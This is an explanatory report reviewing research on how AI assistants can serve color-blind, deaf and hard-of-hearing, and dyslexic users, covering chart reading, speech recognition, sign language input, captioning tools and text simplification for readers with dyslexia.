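The assistant still has to match the lines to the legend correctly, usually by color. In *Do MLLMs See What We See?*, Duan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-VL on 53 questions about 12 types of chart, with five orderings of the answer options for each question. The models got 309 of 1,060 trials wrong. They did well on simple charts but struggled with color-heavy ones. On a shaded map, for example, a model might find the right region but read its shade as 4–6% instead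 of 6–8%.

*ChartAB* (2025) tested how well models report the colors in charts, and every model had a median error above 50 on the same screen-value distance. An error that large wouldn't make a model mistake this red for this green, but it could easily make it mistake one blue for another.

These models are no longer current, but a color-blind user will struggle to catch a swapped name, because checking it requires matching colors they can't tell apart. If the user has the spreadsheet behind the chart, the assistant should take the names and figures from there.

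### Making a chart without removing color

When an assistant draws the chart itself, it can avoid the problem for everyone by writing each product's name at the end of its line and making one line dashed. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a set of tutorials, recommends using distinct markers or line styles and checking the chart in grayscale. The user's type of color blindness hardly matters with two or three lines, but it matters more for a map with ten categories, where there may be no room for labels and no single palette may work well for every type.

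Assistants haven't always made charts accessible to color-blind readers by default. Ford and Rios (2025), in *Does It Run and Is That Enough?*, had GPT-4o-mini draw charts from written descriptions in two collections. Only 33.3% of the charts from one collection and 7.2% from the other met basic guidelines for color-blind readers. A language model graded the charts, and GPT-4o-mini is old, so the exact figures may not mean much now. An assistant that can write the plotting code can also simulate how its palette looks to a color-blind reader before showing the chart.

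An assistant that learns a user is color-blind might overcorrect by drawing everything in gray, which would remove differences the user can see. The distance between the RGB values of Matplotlib's default blue and orange is 279. Simulated deuteranopia reduces it only to about 225, while converting the colors to gray reduces it to about 85. A grayscale check is still useful because a chart that is readable in gray will work for nearly any reader, but the finished chart can use color.

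Leaving color words out of the text is a similar mistake. If a colleague asks in a meeting about "the red line", the user needs to know that it represents tents. The assistant should therefore give the color after the product name, as extra information.

### Choosing clothes

A color-blind man who photographs two socks and asks whether they are both navy wants to know their color, so advice to avoid relying on color would be useless. His type of color blindness hardly matters to the answer. The assistant needs to name the color correctly and say when two shades are too similar for it to tell apart.

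Vision-language models name typical colors more reliably than in-between ones. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, tested six small open models on plain color samples. The models gave the same names as people for 83% to 100% of typical, highly saturated colors. On a fuller set of colors, their names matched those predicted by two mathematical models of human color naming only 64% to 83% of the time.

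Yue and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under standard daylight, each model gave the expected name to only two or three of eight color patches, and nearly all the models misnamed the yellow, purple and brown ones. The researchers used a formula to choose the expected names and had no human answers for comparison, so people might accept some of the "errors".

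Lighting also makes colors harder to judge, since a warm bedroom lamp makes white socks look yellowish. Yue and colleagues asked the models to estimate the light's color temperature, which is about 2,700 kelvin for a warm lamp and 6,500 for daylight. GPT-5.4's estimates were off by an average of 715 kelvin when the image showed a standard color chart and 1,417 when it showed unfamiliar patches. The assistant could suggest photographing both socks together by a window, ideally next to a sheet of white paper.

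### Recoloring an image

How to recolor a chart depends most on the user's type of color blindness. The software has to change the colors the user confuses into ones they can distinguish, and a change that helps with red and green could make blue and yellow harder to tell apart. Many users won't know the technical name for their deficiency, so an assistant can show a few pairs of colors and ask which look alike, or offer two versions of the chart and let the user choose.

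Asking an image generator for suitable colors is unreliable. Zhuang and colleagues generated 320 pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5, in eight categories such as fruit, posters and street views. Some prompts described only the subject, while others asked for a palette suited to red-green color blindness in general or to one specific type. The researchers simulated color blindness and measured how much the edges and textures changed. Asking for a suitable palette generally helped with pictures of candy but made pictures of flowers worse.

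Conventional recoloring software reduced the measured loss in most categories for protanopia but often increased it for deuteranopia. The measure covers only neighboring areas, so it would not include a distant legend. Zhuang and colleagues didn't ask color-blind people whether the recolored images helped.

### Imagining color-blind vision

Several tests are based on the Ishihara plates that opticians use, in which colored dots hide a number. *ColorBlindnessEval* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 500 similar images made for the study. The best, GPT-4o-mini, read 34.4% of the numbers, compared with 96.6% without the background dots. Twenty people without color blindness averaged 89% on a sample of ten images.

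*ChromouVQA* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap on a larger set of tasks. People scored 88.4%, while GPT-4o, the best unmodified model, scored 20.4%. Further training on such images raised a small Qwen model's score from 6.9% to 61.0%. Reading a plate also requires grouping scattered dots into a shape, which the models did poorly, so these scores don't mean that the models were color-blind in the human sense.

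For a color-blind user, a model's ability to work out what that user sees matters more than its ability to explain the condition. Hayashi and colleagues gave six models prompts such as "You are Protanopic" and asked what number they saw on real Ishihara plates. All six could explain the condition, but none gave the expected answer on more than 24% of plates for either type of red-green color blindness. GPT-4o was correct on 90.5% of plates when answering as a person with normal vision. When answering as someone with deuteranopia, it was correct on 5.9%, which was one plate out of 17, and that was a plate everyone reads as 12.

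Newer models have improved only partly. In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) used a clinical test in which people arrange 15 colored caps by hue. Color-blind people make characteristic errors, and Chen took the expected pattern for each type of color blindness from the published scores of 39 people. Each model arranged the caps 20 times for each of three types, with a prompt naming the type and the missing cone. Claude Opus 5.5 made the right kind of error in 44 of 60 arrangements, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 37 and GPT-6 Sol in 13.

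Opus and Gemini were right all 20 times for green-blind viewers, but for red-blind viewers Opus was right only 7 times and Gemini only twice, because they usually gave the green-blind answer. When Chen left out the description and changed the colors of the caps to simulate each deficiency, all three models scored between 54 and 59.

Role-playing a color-blind person is harder than advising one, and a model that fails at the role-play may still be able to warn against pairing red with green. But the result suggests that an assistant should check a chart by running a color-blindness simulation and looking at the altered image, instead of imagining how the user sees it.

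Few studies appear to have looked at color-blind people using AI assistants, though Machado and colleagues did test their simulation with color-blind participants. The tests above measure whether a model can name a color or imitate a color vision deficiency, not whether it helps a color-blind reader understand a chart.

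## Deaf and hard-of-hearing users of voice and text assistants

A deaf person who types a question to a chatbot and reads the answer usually needs no special adaptation. Deafness starts to matter when the assistant speaks or takes spoken input, and how much it matters depends on the person's hearing, speech and first language.

### Signers, speakers and implant users

Someone who has used American Sign Language (ASL) since childhood may rarely speak and may have learned English as a second language. Another deaf person may prefer to talk but have an accent that speech recognition handles badly. A teacher who lost her hearing at 65 speaks and reads as she always has, so she mainly needs spoken replies shown as text.

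A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical signals for the hearing nerve. A user with one may understand a spoken reply in a quiet kitchen but miss it when someone runs the tap. In *Automated scoring of speech audiometry for cochlear implant listeners*, 15 implant users repeated sentences played in quiet and in noise, and got about 61% of the key words right.

These groups overlap, and many people sign in one setting and speak in another. But most people with hearing loss don't sign. *Nothing about us without us* (2025) cites WHO figures of over 1.5 billion people with hearing loss, 430 million of them with severe loss. Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users' hands* (2026) gives an estimate of 70 million deaf and hard-of-hearing people who use a sign language, or about 5% of the 1.5 billion.

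### Two ways for voice mode to fail

One hard-of-hearing user saw no reason to mention their hearing loss in a text chat, and doing so can have a drawback, since answers that mention hearing loss sometimes take a negative tone. In voice mode, the same user may miss the reply, and the system may fail to recognize the question. These two problems make each other worse. A deaf person without captions who asks about boiling eggs may not realize that the system answered about boiling legs, a mistake a hearing person would notice at once.

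Voice assistants can fairly easily caption their replies for deaf and hard-of-hearing users, but recognizing these users' speech is harder. In *Quantification of Automatic Speech Recognition System Performance*, Zhao, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran recordings of 24 deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers and nine hearing speakers through systems from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The average word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) was 52.6% for the deaf and hard-of-hearing group and 5.0% for the hearing group.

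Error rates varied widely around the average. The rate was 9.5% for speakers whom the researchers classed as highly intelligible and 85.9% for the least intelligible. People who lost their hearing before learning to speak had a rate of 80.5%, compared with 37.1% for those who lost it later. The rate was 70.2% for people who communicated mainly by signing and 19.7% for those who used only speech. An assistant can therefore infer very little about whether voice input will work from knowing only that a user is deaf.

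Speech recognizers have improved, but much of the recent work on atypical speech leaves out deaf speakers. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, further trained a public recognizer on about 950 hours of speech from the Speech Accessibility Project. This cut its character error rate on 41 new speakers from 12.2% to 6.1%. The project covers speakers with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke, but not deafness. Similar training might well help deaf speakers, but it would first require collecting recordings of their speech.

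### Alexa by voice, helper or touchscreen

*Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (DeVries, Okosi and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods of controlling Amazon's Alexa for deaf people who speak. Of the 20 participants, ten identified as Deaf, eight as hard of hearing and two as Deaf-Blind. Eight participants had cochlear implants, and all 20 used ASL for some of their communication. Each participant used each method to do ten tasks, such as changing the color of a light, on an Echo Show that captioned Alexa's replies.

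In one condition, participants spoke directly to the device. In another, a researcher in a separate room watched them on video and repeated their commands in clearer English. The researcher stood in for commercial software that learns a person's speech and re-speaks it, because training that software would have taken each participant hours.

The third method used a tablet with suggestions from GPT-4o. The model used the user's past commands and a description of the room to suggest verbs such as "Turn", "Set" and "Play". If the user tapped "Set", it offered tasks such as setting a timer, then prompted the user for any missing detail and suggested answers. Once the user confirmed the command, the tablet spoke it to Alexa. Users could also type.

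| Measure | Own voice | Human re-speaking | Touchscreen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability, 0 to 100 | 59.6 | 62.5 | 63.5 |
| User-friendliness, 1 to 7 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.15 |
| Willingness to recommend, −100 to 100 | −5 | −40 | −10 |
| Share who found it easiest | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Approximate seconds until Alexa responded | 2 | 5 | 8–10 |

The differences in usability and user-friendliness were not statistically significant, but with 20 participants, only a large difference would have reached significance. The variation among participants is more informative. Alexa made no recognition errors for half of them, and one said they were "shocked" that it understood every command. For two others, it recognized nothing they said. One participant who struggled with Alexa had worked in government, where hearing colleagues understood the participant well enough.

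Half the participants got perfect recognition, which is hard to reconcile with an average error rate above 50%. DeVries and colleagues point out that commands follow a few set patterns, so a system can guess them well from limited information. They had also recruited people who used their voices or wanted to use them with voice assistants. Nguyen and colleagues found a related effect. For new speakers, their model's character error rate was 2.6% on sentences that had appeared in training and 6.4% on sentences that hadn't. A chatbot's voice mode has to recognize any sentence, so success at setting timers may be weak evidence that it will work well.

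More participants found touch easiest than any other method, but more than half considered it a poor alternative to speech. It was slow, the buttons moved around, and some people couldn't find the exact brightness they wanted. Touch also requires a free hand, which is a problem for someone kneading dough. Participants often asked to sign instead. DeVries and colleagues cite an earlier study in which signing to Alexa scored 71.6 for usability, though a person, not software, recognized the signs.

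Several participants didn't want to depend on their voices even when speech recognition worked, so an assistant shouldn't treat clear speech as a sign that the user prefers to talk. One participant suggested showing what the system had recognized, which would help with every method. The assistant could display this text beside its reply and wait for confirmation before sending a message or spending money.

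### When English is a second language

American Sign Language (ASL) has a different vocabulary and grammar from English, and signers convey meaning with the face, head and torso at the same time as the hands. Someone who grew up with ASL may therefore read and write English as a second language. There are more than 200 sign languages, and American and British signers use different ones.

That fact doesn't mean that every deaf user needs simpler text. The late-deafened teacher plainly doesn't. Many signers don't either, and 12 of the 20 people in the Alexa study listed written English among their preferred languages. A century of research has stressed deaf children's difficulty in learning to read, but VUMC News (2026), from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, describes a study in which deaf children with cochlear implants often read successfully. The researchers suggest that these children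 may learn to read by a different cognitive route.

Simplified text can leave out something important. A deaf tenant who asks what a lease says about repairs may lose money if the assistant omits the rule that tenants must report damage within 14 days. An assistant that knows only that a user is deaf should give the same answer it would give a hearing user. If the user asks for plainer English, the assistant should shorten the sentences and replace words like "notwithstanding", but keep the 14-day deadline.

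Some deaf people want to improve their English, and simpler text wouldn't help them do that. The National Technical Institute for the Deaf at the Rochester Institute of Technology is building a tutor for them called Grammar Laboratory, with support from Google's philanthropic arm. According to Google's *Natively Adaptive Interfaces*, Erin Finton, who teaches English at the institute, developed the tutor using her own curriculum and the institute's. It runs on Google's Gemini models, which generate multiple-choice questions suited to each student's skills and goals in both ASL and English.

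Croak and Sepah describe the lessons as videos that explain English grammar in ASL, with English captions, spoken narration and transcripts. A student who struggles with an English explanation of the past perfect can watch the explanation in ASL. The tutor changes the language of instruction but still teaches the full grammar. Croak and Sepah give no figures on whether students' writing improves.

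### Signing to an assistant

Until recently, signers couldn't use their own language with a mainstream assistant. In August 2026, Google put American Sign Language input on its Pixel 11 phones. *Here's how to use sign-to-text translation on Pixel 11* (Yuan, 2026) explains that users sign to the front camera, with one hand or two, and get written English. The feature is part of the phone's keyboard, so people can sign a request to Gemini or a web search. They can also sign their side of a conversation in Live Transcribe, Google's captioning app.

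The model behind it, SL2T, translates the positions of points on the signer's body directly into English. Software on the phone finds those points and sends only their coordinates to Google's servers. Many earlier systems first labeled each sign with an English word, which loses facial grammar and the use of space. Google DeepMind trained SL2T on over 100,000 hours of signing in more than 50 sign languages, about a quarter of it in ASL, and found that training on many languages together worked better than training on one.

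SL2T's published examples are fluent but contain errors. In a sentence about a feathered "bird of prey", it misread the fingerspelled "prey", wrote that the creature "eats grey", and left out its claws. An assistant that receives only the English can't check it against what the user signed, so the user needs to see the text before sending it. Someone who reads English as a second language may find such mistakes harder to spot.

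For now, a signer can ask Gemini a question in ASL but must read the answer in English. Google DeepMind lists sign language generation as future work, and *SignGPT* (2026) is a research effort to combine translation with generation. Deaf users have criticized earlier signing avatars for poor translation and oversimplified grammar.

General vision-language models have been much weaker than specialized systems or people at recognizing signing in video. *Sign Language Recognition in the Age of LLMs* (Javorek, Honzík et al., 2026) tested such models on 668 clips, each containing one of 300 ASL signs. The best specialized systems identify about 90% of these signs, and open models scored far lower. Given an alphabetical list of all 300 possible answers, one open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, chose the first word, "about", for 457 of the 668 clips. Larger commercial models did substantially better. On Chinese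 sign language, *CNSL-bench* (2026) found that the models it tested performed far below people. Both tests predate the newest models.

Deaf organizations have objected more to who controls sign language AI than to the technology itself. In *Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the European Union of the Deaf insists that developers must not build it without deaf people's input. Hickman, Hagerty and Powell (2025), in *BSL Is Not for Sale*, examine how British public bodies buy AI for British Sign Language (BSL). According to About Access' *Call for Deaf-led approach to sign language AI procurement*, they found that deaf linguists and BSL users more often test finished systems than help design them. *BSL Is Not for Sale* calls for purchasing standards specific to BSL, independent oversight and deaf-led assessments of a tool's effects.

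Design decisions begin with the training data. In an interview published by Gallaudet University, Miako Villanueva asks whether the recordings represent the variety of deaf communities and everyday signing, and who chooses the labels. A model trained mostly on careful studio signing, for instance, might not understand a grandmother who signs in a regional dialect.

Google has partly answered this criticism by involving deaf people in more than testing a finished product. Sam Sepah, who is Deaf, conceived the SL2T project, deaf partners helped collect the data, and an advisory committee of deaf organizations co-wrote a report on the project's impact. But Google set up that committee for its own product, so it isn't the independent oversight that Hickman and colleagues want.

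### Teaching captions one person's voice

Deaf people who speak often see software garble their words in front of everyone in a meeting. EvolveCaptions tries to fix this by learning from each mistake. Wu and Jain (2026), in *EvolveCaptions*, describe a loop with three stages:

1. A hearing partner watches live captions of the deaf speaker's words and corrects errors or marks doubtful words. If the captions show "fok", the partner might change it to "fork". The speaker can accept the change, revise it or undo it.
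2. GPT-4 writes a short sentence containing the corrected word, such as "She picked up the fork from the table." The speaker records it, or skips it.
3. The system trains its speech recognizer on the new recordings, which takes under a minute, and uses the updated version for the next round of captions.

Twelve deaf and hard-of-hearing people each read five scripts of about 600 words, with updates in between. The median word error rate fell from 49.5% in the first round to 34.5% in the last, and every participant's rate fell. This took a median of about four and a half minutes of recorded speech per person, plus time for reviewing and rerecording. The six hearing partners made an average of 72 corrections or markings per session.

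A caption with a third of its words wrong is still poor. The researchers chose a small recognizer because it could retrain quickly, and a larger one would probably start from a lower error rate. Nobody recorded a similar amount of ordinary speech for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the choice of sentences helped. Speech read from a script is also easier to caption than conversation in which people interrupt each other.

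Participants found recording their speech tiring, but several would do it for work meetings. Some wanted only people who knew them well to correct their captions, and one didn't want to burden colleagues or friends. Participants also worried about someone cloning their voices. An assistant that offered to learn a user's speech would need to let the user delete the recordings.

### Captions for thunder and purring

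Films need captions for sounds as well as speech, and viewers disagree about how sound captions should be written. In *CapTune*, Huang, de Lacerda Pataca and colleagues (2025) built a system that lets each viewer adjust these captions within limits the film's creator sets.

Suppose a creator has written the caption "[Loud thunder sound]". A video model describes the few seconds around the caption, and GPT-4o rates the film's original captions from 1 to 10 for detail and for expressiveness. The creator then uses sliders to set the plainest and richest versions they would accept, checking examples as they go. They can also rewrite a caption or lock it to prevent changes.

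The viewer chooses a point between those limits on a grid. CapTune calculates how far along the allowed range it lies:

position = (viewer's choice − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

CapTune converts a viewer's caption settings into percentages of the range the creator allows. If the creator allows detail levels from 2 to 8 and the viewer picks 6, the setting is 4/6 of the way up the range, or 67%. An expressiveness setting of 5 in a range from 2 to 7 is 60%. CapTune gives GPT-4o the minimum and maximum versions of the caption and prompts it to write one that is 67% more detailed than the minimum and 33% less detailed than the maximum, with similar instructions for expressiveness. In this example, the model produces "[Rumbling thunder crashes violently]". The viewer can separately ask for captions that name the source of a sound, imitate it ("BOOM!") or describe its quality.

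The percentages are less exact than they look because detail has no unit of measurement. Some viewers couldn't see a difference between neighboring settings, and seven of the 12 deaf and hard-of-hearing people who tried CapTune found that adjusting it took trial and error. Still, nine felt more engaged with the videos, and 11 were interested in using it. The study had no comparison group and didn't test how well participants followed the story.

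Viewers' caption preferences depended on their hearing history as well as taste. One viewer didn't know what a dolphin's whistle sounded like, and was delighted when the caption changed to "high-pitched squeak". Another explained that some Deaf people don't know how words sound, so imitations such as "swoosh" may mean little to them. Two warned that expressive captions could be hard for Deaf viewers whose first language isn't English. Nine wanted the system to save their settings, but preferences changed with the type of film, the scene and the viewer's tiredness.

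### Who may change a caption

Seven viewers disliked captions that interpreted sounds. One objected to "[Dolphins splash, full of vitality]", and another wondered whether to trust "[Warm purr]". Seven people with experience making videos had similar complaints. One of them complained that changing "[Anna exhales]" to a sigh of relief settled a question the scene had left open.

These changes affect the content of a caption. A deaf viewer can't listen to the purr to check whether it is warm, just as a blind user can't look at a photo to check its description. The creator knows what is on the soundtrack and should be able to stop a model from making up details. CapTune's upper limit only partly prevents this, because a caption can add something false at any setting.

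The lower limit on caption detail is harder to defend, because a hearing viewer can turn the sound off without the director's permission. Creators use the limit to keep captions clear, and a viewer who cuts too much may miss a knock on the door that matters to the plot. Even so, a deaf viewer who wants only "[Thunder]" should be able to have it, with the fuller caption available on request.

Speech raises a different problem, because someone chose the words. In EvolveCaptions, the hearing partner may correctly hear a word that the software missed, but may also guess wrong or tidy up what the speaker meant. Wu and Jain rightly give the deaf speaker the final decision, because only the speaker knows what they intended, and they can read the caption to check it.

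When a deaf person reads captions of a hearing colleague's speech, the colleague should be able to correct a word the captions got wrong, but not to soften a remark after making it, because everyone else in the room heard the original. If the deaf reader asks an assistant for a shorter version, it can provide one and keep the full wording alongside. It shouldn't shorten the captions unasked just because the reader is deaf.

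## Dyslexic readers and writers

A dyslexic user may take much longer than other people to read an assistant's answer, and typing the question may have been slow too. An assistant can help with both without simplifying the ideas.

### What dyslexia affects

The International Dyslexia Association's *2025 Dyslexia Definition Project* (2025) describes dyslexia as trouble reading or spelling individual words, in accuracy, speed or both, that persists despite teaching that works for a person's classmates. Much of the difficulty lies in decoding, or turning letters into sounds. A dyslexic student may need several seconds to read the word "photosynthesis" but be able to explain the process well aloud. The association reports that general intelligence has little bearing on these difficulties.

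Dyslexia often affects adults differently from children. For *Toward a consensus on dyslexia*, Carroll, Holden and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 60 researchers, teachers, psychologists and dyslexic people to agree on a definition. The panel accepted that some dyslexic adults still misread words, while others mainly read slowly and have trouble spelling.

The evidence on reading comprehension is more mixed. Georgiou, Martinez and colleagues (2021) pooled 76 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Comprehension Deficits in Students with Dyslexia* and found that dyslexic people scored 1.43 standard deviations below others of their age, a large gap they attribute to both weak decoding and weak oral language. *Dyslexia and Developmental Language Disorder* separates the two and reports that, at ages 8 and 9, children with only dyslexia understood text within the normal range, while those who also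 had a disorder of spoken language did not.

A dyslexic user may well follow the ideas in an answer and struggle only with reading the words. Simplifying everything would remove content that this user can understand. In *Beyond Simplification*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 adults with dyslexia-related reading difficulties and consulted five specialists. Some of the adults found oversimplified text patronizing, and the specialists warned that it can drop terms learners already know or want to learn. For example, a biology student who reads only about "how plants make food" still has to recognize "photosynthesis" in the exam.

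### Fonts and spacing

Fonts such as Dyslexie and OpenDyslexic have letters with heavy bottoms and distinctive shapes, meant to keep readers from confusing pairs like b and d. They have done poorly in trials. Joseph and Powell (2022), in *Does a specialist typeface affect how fluently children with and without dyslexia*, compared Dyslexie with Calibri at the same spacing in 71 children, 37 of them dyslexic. The children named single letters more fluently in Dyslexie but read words and passages no better. A larger Dutch study, *Dyslexie font does not benefit reading in children with or without dyslexia*, found no reading benefit for either group. Its first experiment had 170 dyslexic children read in both Dyslexie and Arial, according to DyslexiaHelp's *Does the Dyslexie Font Help Dyslexic Readers?*

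Wery and Diliberto (2016), in *The effect of a specialized dyslexia font, OpenDyslexic, on reading rate*, found that dyslexic pupils read no faster or more accurately in OpenDyslexic than in Arial or Times New Roman, and none of them preferred it.

*Dyslexia and Fonts* reports a contrary result. Dyslexic children read 1.58 syllables per second in a font called EasyReading and 1.42 in Times New Roman, and they made a quarter fewer errors in EasyReading. But typical readers also read faster in EasyReading, and the study did not determine whether the letter shapes or another feature of the font, such as its size, made the difference.

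*The Effects of Altered Font for Students With and Without Decoding Difficulties* (Shewalter, 2025) summarizes a meta-analysis of 13 studies that found altered fonts produced a small improvement in accuracy (0.18 standard deviations) and no significant effect on speed.

*Does word flickering improve reading?* names larger type and wider letter spacing as the only layout options shown to work so far, but the results conflict. In Shewalter's experiment, pupils in grades 3 to 5 read passages at 144 words a minute in spaced Arial, compared with 114 in ordinary Arial. In Times New Roman, spacing slowed them from 120 words a minute to 113. Spacing did not significantly change their speed on lists of single words in either font. Such a large gain in only one typeface suggests that something besides spacing affected the results, perhaps an easier passage.

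There may be no best text setting. Ho Sang and Petrarca (2025), in *Beyond (Type)Face Value*, reviewed 42 studies of ordinary typefaces and concluded that no typeface or size suits everyone in every situation. Some of the accessibility guidelines they compare recommend narrow columns, while another advises against them.

A chatbot usually can't set the font, because the app does that, but it can break a long paragraph in two and put the answer first. If it is producing a document or web page, it can use a plain font at a generous size and let the user change it. It shouldn't switch someone to OpenDyslexic just because they mentioned dyslexia, but it should use the font for someone who likes it.

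### Swapping hard words for easy ones

Replacing rare words with common ones can destroy a sentence's meaning. Hayakawa, Bott and Saggion (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Lexical Simplification*, tested small language models that could run on a phone, so that users wouldn't have to send private text to a company or reveal that they are dyslexic. Each model had to replace one difficult word in a sentence.

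Training a small Llama model on a larger model's word substitutions raised its agreement with human suggestions in English from 27.8% to 54.4%. But when annotators checked samples, they found that this kind of training had not reduced harmful substitutions and had sometimes increased them. Hayakawa and colleagues argue that a bad substitution is worse than none. They found that the probability a model assigned to its chosen word helped identify bad substitutions, so software could keep the original word when that probability is low.

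The test's answer key has a similar problem. In a sentence about zoom lenses, the word to replace is "focal" in "focal length", and the most common human suggestions were "main" and "central". A model that writes "main length" therefore gets full credit, even though the phrase no longer makes sense as an optical term. An assistant would do better to keep "focal length" and explain it in a few words.

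### Why a readability score is a weak target

Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is from features that software can count. The Flesch–Kincaid formula gives a US school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Suppose a dyslexic office manager has to look after a database and asks an assistant to explain this paragraph:

> The server makes an incremental backup each night and a full backup each Sunday. To restore a damaged database, administrators apply the latest full backup, then all later incremental backups in chronological order. If one incremental backup is corrupted, they can recover the database only as it stood at the previous backup.

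An assistant aiming for the lowest possible grade might write:

> The server saves your files each night. If you lose your data, you can use these saves to get it back. If one save goes bad, you may lose some of your work.

A more careful version keeps the terms and splits the steps:

> Each Sunday, the server makes a full backup. Each night, it makes an incremental backup, which holds only what changed since the last backup.
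>
> To restore a damaged database, start with the latest full backup. Then apply each later incremental backup in date order. If one of these is corrupted, you can restore the database only up to the backup before it.

| Version | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52 | 3 | 97 | 13.2 |
| Simplest | 33 | 3 | 35 | 1.2 |
| Careful | 62 | 5 | 89 | 6.2 |

The simplest version scores best, but it leaves out the difference between the two kinds of backup, the need for every backup and the order in which to apply them. A manager who relied on it might delete Sunday's copy to save space, which would make the week's other backups useless. The formula can't detect such errors. Changing "latest" to "oldest" in the careful version would ruin the instructions without changing the grade, because both words have two syllables.

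In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Dyslexia-Friendly Text Summarization Using GPT-4o*, Bhojwani, Kain and Xu (2026) aimed for a score of at least 90 on a related measure, Flesch Reading Ease. It uses the same features, but higher numbers mean easier text, and 90 is usually associated with text for 11-year-olds. GPT-4o first summarized a news article for a dyslexic reader, using common words, active verbs and sentences of fewer than 15 words. If the summary scored below 90, the software sent the model its score and a request for a simpler version, with a limit of four attempts.

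Most of the roughly 2,000 summaries reached the target, about 650 on the first attempt. Those that took three or four attempts tended to score lower on a combined measure of readability and similarity to a reference summary. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the meaning had drifted. They wrote the reference summaries themselves, so the score partly reflects how closely a summary matches their style.

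Their published example also raises doubts about the numbers. They give its final summary a score of 88, but the standard formula gives about 62. By their own formula, the example's combined score would be 0.88, yet they report that no summary scored above 0.73. The summary also replaces proposed amendments to a "fiscal consolidation framework" with "changing how the country manages its money", which could equally describe a tax cut. Training a model to reach a readability target could make all its answers vague in the same way.

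### Protecting the details with DFT-GEN

Yu and colleagues built DFT-GEN to make exam materials easier to read without changing the task. An exam question might ask students to explain two developments "with reference to Source B". If a simplifier shortened this to "Explain the developments", students would lose marks.

DFT-GEN first replaces items such as numbers, dates, quotations and source labels with placeholders so that the language model can't alter them. The model then selects which sentences to rewrite and which keywords to keep, splits long sentences and replaces rare words where that seems safe. A second check compares each result with the original. If a sentence fails, the model tries up to twice to repair it before the software flags it for a person to review.

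Ordinary code then restores the protected items and formats the text. It breaks up blocks longer than 120 characters, separates the source from the question, and normally allows at most six bold phrases. The specialists had warned that too much highlighting tires readers and can look like a hint at the answer.

In a pilot, dyslexic adults read two history passages and answered five simple questions about each. Twenty participants read each version of a passage. The figures below are averages for the two passages, and the time includes answering the questions.

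| Version | Seconds | Correct | Effort, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 293 | 69% | 6.4 |
| Original wording, better layout | 267 | 84% | 4.5 |
| Rewrite from a single prompt | 239 | 85% | 4.9 |
| Older automatic simplifier | 68 | 20% | 6.8 |
| Short summary | 94 | 60% | 1.5 |
| DFT-GEN | 168 | 95% | 1.3 |

Layout alone accounted for more than half of DFT-GEN's gain in correct answers. It is also the least risky change because it doesn't alter the wording. A chatbot can copy much of this layout by using short paragraphs with one step or idea in each.

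The short summary took almost as little effort as DFT-GEN, but readers answered only 60% of the questions correctly. Some questions asked for details that a summary would omit, such as the dollar's share of foreign reserves in 1999 and 2008. Such questions are fair for exam materials but harsh for someone who wants the gist of a news story. An assistant can offer a summary first, labeled as one, and keep the full text available.

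These are striking results for a small pilot, but the researchers caution that two passages and easy questions can't show how well DFT-GEN works in general. In a separate comparison in the same paper, reading times for DFT-GEN were about 200 seconds, still well below those for the original.

### Listening to the answer

Having an answer read aloud removes most of the need to decode it, without cutting any words. It won't help everyone equally, because Georgiou and colleagues also found difficulties with listening comprehension.

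Many people listen to text read aloud while following it on the screen. In pooled trials of reading while listening, which weren't limited to dyslexic readers, comprehension improved by 0.41 standard deviations when the experimenter set the pace, but there was no reliable benefit when readers set their own. Too few trials included struggling readers to establish whether it helps them.

The assistant should provide both speech and text, so that a dyslexic listener can glance back at a number or a name. It should also let the user control the speed.

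### How much dyslexic readers have tested

Researchers have tested fonts the most with dyslexic readers, including several hundred children, and the results are mostly disappointing. Adults have been studied less. Only three of the 42 studies that Ho Sang and Petrarca reviewed were about dyslexia, with 53 participants in total.

Much of the research on rewriting text with language models relies on automatic scores. Neither the GPT-4o summary study nor the word-replacement study had dyslexic participants. Yu and colleagues tested their system with dyslexic adults, but on only two passages, while their automatic tests used 2,280 exam items.

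Those automatic tests may miss subtle changes in meaning. DFT-GEN's accuracy score correlated at only 0.22 with an expert's ratings of how well each text kept its meaning. The score correlated at 0.90 with correct answers in the pilot, but that figure comes from just 12 averages. Two of them belong to the older simplifier, whose output was so damaged that any sensible measure would have ranked it last.

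### Fixing spelling without rewriting the writer

Language models can also help dyslexic people write. LaMPost, a 2022 prototype from Google, was an email editor for adults with dyslexia. It could outline a draft's main ideas, suggest a subject line or rewrite a selected passage. Nineteen dyslexic adults tried it. According to Bhojwani and colleagues, users were enthusiastic about the rewriting, but the model's mistakes made the tool unreliable.

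An assistant's mistakes matter more to dyslexic users because checking a rewrite requires close reading, which is harder for them. If a spelling tool turns "I will definatly be there" into "I will defiantly be there", a fluent reader would probably notice, but a dyslexic writer could easily miss the error and send it.

General assistants can now do everything LaMPost did, and do it far more accurately. The harder question is how much of a draft they should change. Suppose a user asks an assistant to fix the spelling in this email:

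> Hi Sam, sorry I mist the meeting, my trian was canceld. Can we do Thursday insted?

The assistant should return the same two sentences with four words corrected. If it wrote "Please accept my apologies for my absence" instead, the message would not sound like the user to Sam, and the user would have to read a new text to know what it said.

A rewrite can also change the substance of the email by making an apology more abject or a request less firm. If the draft is confusing, the assistant can fix the spelling and offer to reorganize the rest. If the user has already asked for a full rewrite, asking again would only slow them down. The assistant can preserve their voice by keeping their greeting, their usual level of formality and any phrase that already works.

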